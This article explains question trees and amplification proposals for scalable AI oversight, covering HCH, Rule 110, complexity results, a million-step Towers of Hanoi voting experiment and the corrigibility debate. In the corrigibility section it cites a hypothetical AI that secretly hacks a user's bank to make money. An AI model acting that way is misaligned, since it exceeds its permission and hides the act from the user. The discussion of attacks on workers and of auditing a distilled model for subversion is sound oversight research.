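# Whether a Tree of Short-Lived Workers Can Understand What No Single Worker Understands

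## Question trees, short-lived workers, and three kinds of learning

A question tree is a method for answering a hard question by dividing it among many workers. One worker receives the question, splits off subquestions and passes each to a fresh worker, who may split it again. Each worker, a person or an AI model, has limited time, sees only a small part of the whole and keeps no memory afterwards. AI safety researchers took up the method because they expect AI systems to do work that no person can judge unaided, and a tree of workers might be able to judge it. They call the wider problem of overseeing such work scalable oversight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the best-known proposals from 2016 on, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists one of them, iterated amplification, among the main techniques in the field.

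People usually come to understand a difficult subject by working on it for months or years. No worker in a question tree stays that long, and researchers have disagreed for about ten years over whether the tree as a whole can still come to understand something that none of its workers understands.

### One question, three workers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who must decide which of two designs for a public transit system is better. She asks one worker to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total cost, and a third to look for risks in each. The question about cost is still too large, so the worker comparing costs asks fresh workers about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and how to weigh present costs against later ones. The worker on construction looks up comparable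 projects. Each worker reports back to whoever asked the question. The person at the top reads three short replies and decides, among other things, how much reliability is worth in money. She never sees the comparable projects, and the worker who found them never learns which design she chose.

Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of problem-solving under the name "factored cognition", described a set of rules for it in a May 2018 talk. Each worker gets a workspace with one question in it and can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. A budget limits how many subquestions the worker can ask, and the worker has perhaps 15 minutes. If every worker asks three subquestions and the tree goes ten levels deep below the root, it has 88,573 workers. Together they do about eleven years of full-time work, though each works for only 15 minutes. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive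 tasks* adds the simplifying assumption that all workers have the same background knowledge, which rules out a hidden expert somewhere in the tree. Whatever the tree knows beyond what one worker knows must therefore come from what the workers read or from how their answers combine.

Christiano named the idealised version HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. Weak HCH lets workers only ask, split and answer questions; strong HCH also lets them message one another and share a memory. Because the definition refers to itself, it yields a definite answer only when the questions keep getting smaller until a copy can answer unaided. If the person merely repeats the machine's reply, for example,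 "yes" and "no" both satisfy the definition. HCH also depends on who the person is and how long each copy may think, so a claim about HCH is incomplete unless it states the time limit.

### Amplification and distillation

Nobody could run such a tree at full size, so Christiano's proposal builds it one layer at a time. Amplification makes a more capable system by letting one agent delegate subquestions to many copies of itself or of a helper. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for a person H who works with copies of a model X. H asks a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, a copy of X answers each, and H then writes the final answer. Distillation trains X to produce that final answer directly, and the improved X becomes the helper in the next round. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. X learns to copy the answers H can give alone, H can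 then handle slightly harder questions with X's help, and X learns those too. With two helpers per question, after n rounds X approximates a tree of on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> workers.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model must work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find the item's place after 40 shuffles, H asks for its place after 20, then asks where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of H, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split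 up interesting real tasks.

Training also discards the tree. The distilled model reproduces the tree's answers but may reach them by heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Evidence that the tree understands something is therefore not automatically evidence that the model does, or vice versa.

### Why the workers are short-lived and see little

Human work that takes a long time is too expensive to collect as training data. A thousand recorded examples of 15-minute work take 250 hours to make, while a thousand examples of a year's work take a thousand working years. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans uses "slow judgment" for judgments that take a long time because they involve chains of reasoning, experiments or discussion with experts. Ought reported in 2018 that it had proved hard to make even non-trivial predictions of people's answers in its dataset of such judgments. For some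 questions, more money cannot speed up data collection. Someone who wants to learn from the long-term health of transit systems, for example, has to wait about ten years for each new data point.

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives a different argument, based on security. He calls a message an attack if it makes a worker stop cooperating, as a clever argument for sabotage might. Adding more copies of the worker is no defence, since an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all, but asking smaller questions might be. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a person asked to make up questions by a varied, partly random procedure would come up with Q, so more probable questions count as simpler. If the simplest attack on a worker has complexity k<sub>A</sub>, and the tree can break every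 question into pieces simpler than k<sub>A</sub>, then no worker ever meets an attack, and the group withstands inputs that would make any single worker stop cooperating.

Splitting tends to produce simpler questions because the same subquestion serves many larger ones. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up in questions about both the causes of the Great Depression and the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to drop about five bits of information about its parent for the complexity to fall.

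He feels fairly safe relying on a set of 10<sup>8</sup> questions that contains no attack, and fairly unsafe at 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing could reach the lower figure. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds for a working year produce about two million, and he guesses that people trying to write attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. These are one person's guesses, and he says his measure of complexity cannot be the right one.

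Short steps are also easier to check. Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. Someone who works on a problem for a month forms impressions that no record contains. A worker who starts fresh and leaves after 15 minutes has little chance to form any, so an inspector can see nearly everything that passes from one step to the next. But the impressions that build up over a month are much of what people mean by understanding a subject, so short stints also limit what each worker can learn.

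Arguments about question trees often confuse a limit on a worker's time with a limit on how much the worker may read. William Saunders distinguishes the two in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). Under high-bandwidth oversight, a worker has between 15 minutes and a day and may look at as much of the material as fits into that time. Under low-bandwidth oversight, a worker may receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and passes anything larger to other workers without looking at it. Saunders equates Christiano's range of 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs with roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

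With inputs that small, one could in principle list in advance the worker's response to each one and replace the worker with that table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large assembly of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could. Much of what people know helps them only when they see a whole task, so low-bandwidth workers can't use it. In his view, high-bandwidth oversight lets an AI learn from people how to reason, while low-bandwidth oversight requires people to work out explicitly how to reason before the AI can learn from them.

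The security argument supports the low-bandwidth version, which Saunders takes to be the one Christiano has in mind. An experiment in which people read freely for 15 minutes tests the high-bandwidth version. If they fail, low-bandwidth workers would fail too. If they succeed, someone still has to show that each of their 15-minute tasks breaks down into pieces of a few words.

### Three kinds of learning

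Ought singled out problems for which people normally learn concepts over an extended period as a particularly hard case for factored cognition. Its example is an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader has by then solved dozens of simpler exercises and built up the structures and habits needed to approach this one, but a worker in a tree starts without that preparation. Earlier workers can pass on what they learned only as externalized knowledge, meaning text or data that later workers can consult, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out that notes help only if workers can write and read them within the time they have. In the 2018 talk, Ought suggested turning the relevant passages of the textbook piece by piece into explicit statements, so that later workers could ask whether one statement follows from another, but admitted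 that it was not clear how to do this. A practical test is to give the tree the textbook and then set new exercises that the book does not answer and that require using the concept in an unfamiliar setting, since reciting the definition correctly would prove very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, aimed his 2018 objection at this kind of learning.

Absorbing a large body of knowledge is a different problem, because each piece of it may be easy. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred-page design document and a question about the largest risks in carrying out the design. They hope that H can divide the question until each part depends on an isolated fact in the document. That works if someone knows which facts to ask for. Suppose page 12 gives the tightest bend the trains can take, and page 80 describes a tunnel with a tighter bend. Neither the worker who reads page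 12 nor the one who reads page 80 has a reason to look for the other fact. Someone who had read the whole document might notice the conflict. The test for this kind of learning is therefore a question whose answer links distant facts, where neither passage hints at the other and a search for the words of the question finds neither.

Intuition from long experience may never have existed in words. Ought mentions people who give up on a puzzle, go to bed and know the answer in the shower the next morning, and people who judge whether a politician's statement is true by gradually adjusting an internal picture they could not describe. To test whether the tree can match this kind of intuition, one can collect new cases that experienced people judge well at a glance, ask the tree for verdicts without requiring reasons, and score the verdicts against what turned out to be true. The tree may take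 thousands of steps to make a judgment that takes an expert two seconds. That is acceptable for training a model, since distillation could make the judgment fast again. But the tree still has to reach the right verdict, and workers who cannot say what they are responding to have no obvious way to divide the work.

### Three claims about what a tree can do

The debate often conflates three claims that need separate evidence. One is that the tree gives right answers. Anyone can test this by scoring the answers, but a good score is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In Ought's system, a worker may apply an operation to every item of a list without knowing what the operation or the list is about, and a tree of such workers can reach a correct answer by enumeration alone. Ought accepted this because it planned to replace the resource-intensive computation with a trained model, and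 a right answer is a usable training signal however the tree reached it.

A stronger claim is that the tree holds knowledge that no worker holds. For this to be true, its notes and stored answers would have to support answers to many questions about a subject, including questions nobody foresaw when the workers wrote the notes. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define such a standard. He asks whether a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation, and he believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets that standard. This is more demanding than an exam because it compares the system with another computation. Suppose a model trained on the records of many transit projects has learned that a certain layout tends to fail. A tree that evaluates the model's proposals can score well on every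 question its designers thought to set and still know nothing about the layout. It would then approve or reject proposals without knowing the fact that should decide them.

Someone could grant both of these and still deny that the workers can steer a tree that knows more than they do. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), an account of Christiano's views that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, gives the example of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of workers proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group, not knowing what the views are for, raises the count by counting every view three times, even though each worker is honest and does the task well. *Universality and security amplification* gives a subtler case, in which a worker asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which action is best according to those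 values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they set the tree optimising for a description that may be wrong, and the user no longer has a say. Christiano concludes that the person directing the tree needs more than good sense and has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the trouble.

Distillation also creates a control problem, because the trained model may be more capable than the helpers that helped train it. In the plan Zhu describes, the amplified system, which is slower but stronger than the new model, examines the model's reasoning at random intervals and penalises it heavily for any sign of subversion. This works only if the amplified system understands what the model is doing, so the plan for steering depends on the claim about knowledge. Zhu calls it an open question how to make a group of well-behaved agents more capable without introducing bad behaviour.

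## What a tree can compute and remember, from 2016

Workers who keep no memory can still build on one another's work if each leaves something for the next. How much the group can know depends on the form of what they leave.

### A chain of notes

In the simplest arrangement that Ought considers, workers work on the same problem one after another. Each receives the question, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of workers still to come, and spends 15 minutes improving the answer. Because later workers can revise what earlier ones sketched, the chain can do far more than one person could in 15 minutes. Researchers have since had language models keep notes in a similar way.

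Adding workers gives the chain more time, but its memory is limited to the notes that one worker can read. If a worker reads 250 words a minute and can spend five of the 15 minutes reading, the notes can never exceed 1,250 words, however many workers contribute. Once the notes reach that length, anyone who wants to add a fact has to cut or compress another. If worker 5,000 cuts a detail that worker 9,000 turns out to need, nobody can recover it.

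The chain can't start some tasks, such as sorting a list of a million items, because the input is too long for the first worker to read. Splitting the task among many workers doesn't solve this if every question has to contain all the material it is about.

### Pointers to messages and to workers

Both Ought and Christiano get around the problem with pointers, which are short labels that stand for messages stored elsewhere. A worker who receives the question "What is #1 times #2?" can pass both labels on to other workers without looking at the numbers, or can open one and read it. To give a worker a novel, someone can send the opening sentences and a pointer to the next message, which contains a little more text and another pointer. Ought can give workers a list or book of any length this way, though no worker sees more than a few lines at a time.

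A message can also contain several pointers. If each message has ten, a worker at the top can reach any of a million messages in six steps. The hundred-page transit design from the earlier example might begin with a message that reads "The design consists of routes [red], vehicles [blue] and costs [green]", where each colour is a pointer to another short message with pointers of its own. The whole design is then a tree of short messages, and a worker can use one branch without having read the others. This depends on good labels. With poor ones, the worker who reads about the tunnel still has no reason to look up how tightly the trains can turn.

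Strong HCH uses pointers to workers as well as to messages, so whoever asked a question can ask the same worker another one or pass the pointer to someone else. In Ought's example, a worker who has just worked out the size of an American football field then gets the question "What about a soccer field?", which makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous exchange.

The pointer refers to a worker at a particular moment. After the exchange about football there are two versions of the worker, one who remembers it and one who has never heard the question, and others can consult either of them as often as they like. Nobody can freeze and copy a person like this, so for trials with people Ought suggests giving the follow-up question to somebody else, who first reads the record of the earlier exchange. This loses anything the original worker thought but did not write down.

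Christiano also forbids workers to alter a stored message. They can only write a new one, which may reuse parts of the old. If a worker could change a shared record, the change might affect distant workers who relied on it for purposes the first worker didn't know about, so everyone would need to agree in advance on what each record was for. When records never change, a worker only has to judge what reply would help the person who asked.

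Ought also explored a looser design in which workspaces stay open after producing an answer. The workspace for "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" might start with "I don't know", which workers would then improve one after another through small edits. Whenever an answer changed, the system would mark the workspaces that relied on it as out of date, and workers would revise those too. Such a tree could correct its earlier mistakes and keep the corrections. But no worker sees enough to decide which workspace most needs attention, so Ought would leave that choice to an algorithm. Ought had only a guess about how the algorithm should divide the budget.

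A group can now hold more knowledge than one worker can read. Suppose a worker who knows no calculus has to help design a rocket. Weak HCH would probably struggle, because each worker would have to derive the calculus it needed or receive it in the question. In strong HCH, earlier workers could have written the calculus into shared memory, and later workers could look up one rule at a time. This explains where the knowledge would be stored, but not how workers who don't know calculus would come to write it down.

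### Meta-execution

By 2017 Christiano preferred a method of amplification he called meta-execution, which combines pointers and returning workers with an extra layer of indirection: another group of workers decides what a worker should do with a question, a decision the worker would make alone in an ordinary tree. The system creates a fresh worker and gives them the question "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The worker sees this sentence but not the state or the input. They can open a pointer, create a new worker, send a message to a worker and read the reply, or give an answer and stop.

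A budget keeps the process finite. The system might give the top worker a billion operations. Looking at a message or asking another worker a question uses one operation, and a worker who asks a question must also give the other worker part of its remaining budget to answer it. A worker with no operations left must reply immediately, even if only to report that the task needs a larger budget.

Even the final answer comes out in pieces. To output a sentence, the system asks for its first character and then for the rest. It can identify the character by asking for its numerical code, and find the code by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is even, so that every reply is a yes or no. Ought shows how an input can be broken up in the same way, as "the word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5", so a worker can help reply to a letter without reading a whole sentence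 of it.

This suits low-bandwidth oversight, but somebody then has to work out an explicit method even for reading. Critics soon objected that such workers are merely components of an algorithm.

### An example: Rule 110

Rule 110 shows how far a group can get when its workers know almost nothing. It is a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change together at every step. A cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours:

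| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each worker has this table and one instruction. To find the value of a cell at some step, the worker asks three other workers for the values of that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, then looks up the result in the table. A worker asked about step 0 reads the value from the starting row. The workers don't know what the row represents or why anyone wants the answer.

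Let the starting row contain a 1 in cell 10 and 0 everywhere else, and let the question be "What is in cell 9 after three steps?" The relevant part of the row develops like this:

| Step | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 | Cell 10 | Cell 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No worker sees this grid. The worker at the top asks for cells 8, 9 and 10 at step 2. The worker on cell 8 asks for cells 7, 8 and 9 at step 1, receives 0, 0 and 1, finds 001 in the table and reports 1. The worker on cell 9 receives 0, 1 and 1, the worker on cell 10 receives 1, 1 and 0, and both also report 1. The worker at the top now has 111, which the table turns into 0.

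This takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 workers, many of whom do the same work. For instance, all three workers at step 2 ask for cell 9 at step 1. If the system stores each answer and reuses it when another worker asks the same question, it needs only 16 workers.

The saving from stored answers grows quickly with the number of steps. For a question about one cell after 20 steps, a tree without stored answers needs 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3<sup>20</sup> = (3<sup>21</sup> − 1)/2 = 5,230,176,601 workers. A tree with stored answers needs one worker for each cell that can affect the result: one at step 20, three at step 19, five at step 18, and so on to 41 at step 0, for a total of 21<sup>2</sup> = 441. If each worker takes ten seconds, the 441 workers need about 74 minutes in total, while the five billion need more than 7,000 working years.

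Storing answers lets the tree do more with the same amount of computation. It doesn't change the tree's conclusions, because identical workers would give the same answer to the same question anyway. Pointers let the tree reuse answers for questions that are similar but not identical. Ought gives the example of finding the length of a list. If the list is empty, a worker answers zero. Otherwise, it asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds one. The worker never looks at the items, so the system can store these two responses and reuse them for any list.

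Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. To run a program on it, someone encodes the program and its data in the starting row, on top of a particular repeating background pattern. Enough workers who each know only eight lines could therefore play chess, forecast the weather or run any other program, given a suitable starting row. This refutes the argument that a tree can't do something merely because no worker can do it or lives long enough to learn how. If a computer program could understand a subject, a tree of these workers could run that program.

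The proof shows what a tree can compute in principle, with no limit on the number of workers. Even with stored answers, a question about one cell after a billion steps takes about 10<sup>18</sup> workers. The proof also gives no reason to think the tree can be controlled. If the starting row encoded a harmful program, the workers would still apply the table faithfully, and none of them could tell that the program was harmful. Ought proposed a "reflect" command that gives a worker a pointer to the record of the whole computation, so that other workers can check, for example, whether it included a search through more than a million options. But Ought saw that this might be circular, because making sense of a huge computation piece by piece is the kind of hard problem that the tree may be unable to solve.

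### What weak and strong HCH can solve

The form in which workers pass on information affects how hard a problem they can solve. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked out some of the consequences in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). A complexity class groups problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their length. The class P, for example, contains the problems whose solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of their length.

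Hubinger treats the person in HCH as an algorithm that reliably solves every problem in P and nothing harder. The person can question a trained model, and reading a reply takes no more time than its length requires. Hubinger also assumes that training has worked perfectly, so the model answers exactly as the person would with the model's help. A proposal then "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy that makes any model trained this way answer correctly.

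In all of his proofs, the workers imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell at a time on an endless tape. The proofs differ in what one worker passes to the next.

| Version | How workers handle the tape | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH, original proof | Each copies out the whole tape | PSPACE: the memory needed grows no faster than a power of the problem's length |
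| Weak HCH, improved proof | Each asks about single cells at an earlier step | EXP: the time needed may grow exponentially, for example as 2<sup>n</sup> |
| Strong HCH | Each follows pointers from cell to cell | R: every yes-or-no problem that some program can settle in finite time |

The original proof for weak HCH uses a chain of workers to run a machine. Each worker receives the tape, carries out one step and sends the updated tape to the next worker. This works as long as the tape is short enough for a worker to read and copy.

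In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger removed the need to copy the tape. A worker receives a question such as "Which symbol was three cells to the left of the machine's head after 5,000 steps?" and answers it by asking about step 4,999, as in the Rule 110 example. These questions stay short even when the computation is enormous, since a hundred-digit number can identify any of 10<sup>100</sup> steps. Weak HCH can therefore handle a tape far too long to write out, as long as the numbers in the questions remain readable.

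Pointers also remove that restriction. Workers can store the tape as a linked list, in which each cell points to its neighbours, so a worker can carry out each step of the machine with the same small effort however long the tape grows.

All these results are lower bounds, so the proposals may be able to do more than Hubinger proved. But the results assume perfect training, which is doubtful. One commenter on Hubinger's first post argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so the perfectly trained models in the proofs will never exist, and safety arguments that rely on them would not apply to any real model. Hubinger agreed with the main point but did not think it was necessarily bad news for the proposals. He thought it meant that researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfectly trained models.

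Another commenter said that P describes people poorly. A person can solve a small logic puzzle even if the general problem is, as far as anyone knows, outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe what happens as problems grow without limit, while people and budgets are limited. The results are most useful for comparing ways of passing on information, and they support the move from notes to pointers.

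### One worker who never leaves

Strong HCH gets part of its power from letting a person return to the same worker, and this led to an objection. After a few rounds of amplification and distillation, the trained model may be more capable than the person who consults it. If the person can go back to the same copy of the model as often as they like, and the copy remembers everything so far, they have no reason to divide the question. They can give the whole question to one copy and keep telling it to continue, so that copy does all the work and the rest of the tree goes unused.

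Such an arrangement might produce good answers, but the person would then be overseeing a single agent that thinks for a very long time, and the arguments for short-lived workers don't apply to such an agent. The person could agree not to use the system this way, but then the number of times a worker may return becomes a setting that trades security against capability, and strong HCH is not a clear improvement on weak HCH.

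Ought's substitute for returning workers avoids much of the difficulty. If a new worker answers each follow-up question from the written record, only the record survives, and inspectors can read it. Once the record is too long for one worker, the system has to store it behind pointers and use several workers to consult it, so the tree is needed again. The objection therefore depends mostly on how much a worker can bring to a question without anyone else having read it, and less on how often others may call on that worker.

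### A million moves without an error

A long computation by many workers also has to work despite their mistakes. Ought had already noted that the more workers a system uses, the more likely it is that one of them fails. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a remedy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models that tried to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

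Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. It returned the next move and the resulting position. This is a chain of notes that never get longer. Twenty disks on three pegs have about 3.5 billion possible positions, so 32 bits can record any of them.

At this length, even a very accurate worker almost certainly fails. If each move has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance of a flawless run is 0.9999<sup>1,048,575</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>45</sup>.

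The remedy was to vote on every move. The system collected answers from independent calls until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single call is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

At 99.99% accuracy, a lead of two votes raises the chance of a flawless run from almost zero to about 99%, and a lead of three reduces the risk of failure to about one in a million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost rises little faster than the length of the task. This depends on small steps, because if one call made hundreds of moves, two calls would seldom agree on the whole sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of moves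 per call.

For the full run they used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a lead of three votes. Answers of normal length were wrong about once in a thousand moves. At that rate, the formula above gives about a 35% chance of a flawless run with a lead of two, and about 99.9% with a lead of three. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting protects against independent mistakes but does little when every call makes the same one. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. They also threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong. Accuracy fell to around 90% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Even so, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

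Another experiment supports the view that models that already have the method fail on this puzzle because of slips in execution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule for solving a ten-disk version and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. The rule chooses which disk to move from the position of the last 1 in the move number, written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the player moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, as expected if small random errors were accumulating.

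If the vote lets a wrong position through, the next worker is isolated and has no history that would reveal the error. *LEAD* (2026) uses the one-move-per-call method as a baseline on the Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, and describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in long chains of reasoning.

The million-move run is strong evidence that a great many short-lived workers can carry out a long procedure reliably, but not that they can learn anything, because every worker had the complete strategy in its instructions. Only the position of the disks changed from one worker to the next.

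### Who supplies the procedure

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy to measure its ability to follow a plan separately from the insight needed to find one. Language models usually propose this plan themselves if nobody supplies one. But the experimenters also decided in advance what would count as a step, and they describe the automatic discovery of good ways to divide a task as an open question.

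The mathematical results depend on outside help in the same way. In the Rule 110 example, someone has to write a starting row that encodes the right program. In Hubinger's proofs, the person follows a strategy built around a Turing machine that already solves the problem. One commenter on Hubinger's first post observed that a problem is in P if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows how to find one.

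People, unlike the workers in the Rule 110 example, can look for a procedure themselves. Christiano believes that most people above some threshold of ability, but not chimpanzees, are universal reasoners, who could work out arbitrarily complex things if they reflected for long enough. One argument for this position, from 2018, starts from the assumptions that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress a hundred times slower. After three such drops, a person with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years.

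The figures are guesses, and the argument depends on the assumption that a hundred years of slower thought can always replace a year of faster thought. It also depends on one person doing all that thinking, remembering it and getting better at mathematics along the way. In a tree, millions of people would each spend 15 minutes or a day on the problem, and they would have to discover the concepts that the proof requires, recognise their value and write them down so that a newcomer could use them. Pointers and stored answers give them a place to keep such concepts but no method for discovering them.

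## Translation and knowledge that cannot be put into words, 2018

Shared memory can hold only what somebody has written down. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had followed Christiano's proposals closely, suggested translation as an example of a skill that people have but can't write down. A translator has seen many French phrases next to their English equivalents and has learned to predict the translation of new ones. They can use this ability to translate a sentence, but they can name only a few of the rules they follow.

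Such knowledge is tacit. Translators use it on whole sentences but can't state it or apply it to the pieces. The French word *avocat*, for example, can mean a lawyer or an avocado. A translator who reads the whole sentence picks the right meaning, usually without noticing that there was a choice. A worker who receives only the word would have to ask about the rest of the sentence, and would do so only if they already knew that the word had two meanings.

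Christiano agreed that some human abilities are lost when a task is split among workers, but he proposed splitting tasks anyway. No worker would see the whole French sentence, so translations would get worse. After enough rounds of amplification, he wrote, the result might be an agent that knows no French and can only recommend looking in a dictionary. In effect, the plan replaces the original person with what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only the billion most common questions.

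Christiano thought this might be acceptable if a large group of impoverished workers could still learn what each of them lacked. They could study outside material, question human experts and distil what they learned into a stored state, which could be as rich as what a directly trained model would have learned. The tree would then translate well again, although none of its workers knew French. Gaining knowledge this way carries some risk, because outside material can also mislead the workers. He hoped at least to keep that risk separate from the problem of training the agent.

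### Understanding what someone wants

Wei Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the same loss affects much more than translation. Corrigibility, as he used the word, is roughly an AI's disposition to help its user and keep the user in control. He began by observing that splitting a task takes skill, because a worker who divides a request has to understand what the user meant, know how to achieve it, and judge what the user would and wouldn't want along the way.

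Wei Dai said that when he tries to be helpful in this sense, he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. Then he looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. Like the translator, he cannot spell out how he does this. If workers who see little also share the work of dividing a request, they lose access to most of this ability.

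The workers may not notice the loss. People with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, so a worker with too little context will see only the literal meaning of a request and have no reason to ask for clarification. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI hacks into the user's bank undetected, because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals.

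Wei Dai then applied Christiano's remedy to this case. The tree could learn what "being helpful" means from texts, recordings and conversations with people outside it. But if the workers do little beyond carrying out literal instructions, it is unclear why a developer should use them instead of training a model directly on the same material. The people outside the tree can also be manipulated, as the workers can. If the tree asks them large, rich questions, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but it won't get the information it needs by asking only small ones. He concluded that he saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

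Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigibility", as Wei Dai later acknowledged in an added note. For Christiano, corrigibility concerns what the AI is trying to do. An AI that hid the theft because it expected the user to object would be incorrigible, while one that misjudged the user's morals would be making a mistake, though he thought a competent agent would avoid that mistake. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against the user and gets better at modelling people and detecting ambiguity as the tree grows. He was not optimistic about finding a core that was already good at both.

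This reply separates bad motives from poor understanding, which matters for safety. But it doesn't restore the workers' lost understanding, and a tree that tries to help can still misread a request. Wei Dai therefore restated his worry as one about competence. He argued that until the tree has learned to model people, it will either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't expect the tree to be much more dangerous than a human assistant, because he thought its ability to model people would depend mostly on the capacity of the trained model.

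Alex Zhu added examples from business. He suggested that when Google's founders looked for a chief executive, they needed someone technical and brilliant who was also "a hippie at heart", and that they would have struggled to explain the last requirement to a conventional manager. Christiano accepted that people have a lot of this implicit knowledge, but denied that a safe AI must learn to represent the world as people do.

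### Preparing a worker in advance

Saunders pointed out that the limits on a worker's time and reading apply only while the worker is answering a question. Before the tree starts, people can read and discuss as much as they like, so researchers could train the workers in AI safety, write a manual on how small questions can mislead, and try to trick the workers to find their weaknesses.

Saunders asked whether a community of AI researchers, given a long time to think, could train someone so that this person and a group of assistants would find an ambiguity. This avoids assuming that one person could spot it unaided in 15 minutes. He admitted that the approach looked hard and might fail, and he wanted to see experiments.

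Wei Dai answered that writing such training seemed as hard as writing a computer program that models people and detects the errors in its own model. The workers can't use their natural feeling for people on such small inputs, and they can't see how it works by introspection, so the instructions would have to spell out every step. Workers who only follow them are "human transistors", and the developers could just as well run the instructions on a computer.

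Saunders tried to show with an example that workers on small inputs still contribute knowledge of their own. A worker receives one word, with pointers to the parts of the sentence before and after it, and has to ask other workers to consider the sentence under each possible meaning of the word. A programmer could automate this with a dictionary. But if no dictionary existed, preparing a person for the task would take far less effort than writing a dictionary, because the person already knows what the words mean. Wei Dai was not satisfied, since dictionaries do exist and don't cost much to produce. Christiano replied that the same approach would work for grammatical phrases of up to ten words. This is a better example, because nobody could compile a dictionary of all such phrases.

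Christiano also gave two general reasons for using amplification even if the workers follow rules. First, people who handle rather small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code. Second, and more important in his view, a developer may be able to write an algorithm that works but is far too slow to run, perhaps exponentially slow. Amplification and distillation could then produce a fast approximation that competes with other AI systems. The algorithmic experiments by Christiano and colleagues worked this way.

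Wei Dai observed that such a system wouldn't need people, and Christiano didn't dispute this. He thought that if his approach worked, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understood, and about a 50% chance it would use a messy one learned from people. In the first case, it would be accurate to describe the workers as transistors, but he didn't regard that as an objection. The tree would still lack tacit knowledge, so its success would depend on whether it could acquire that knowledge from outside.

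### Translating by way of meaning

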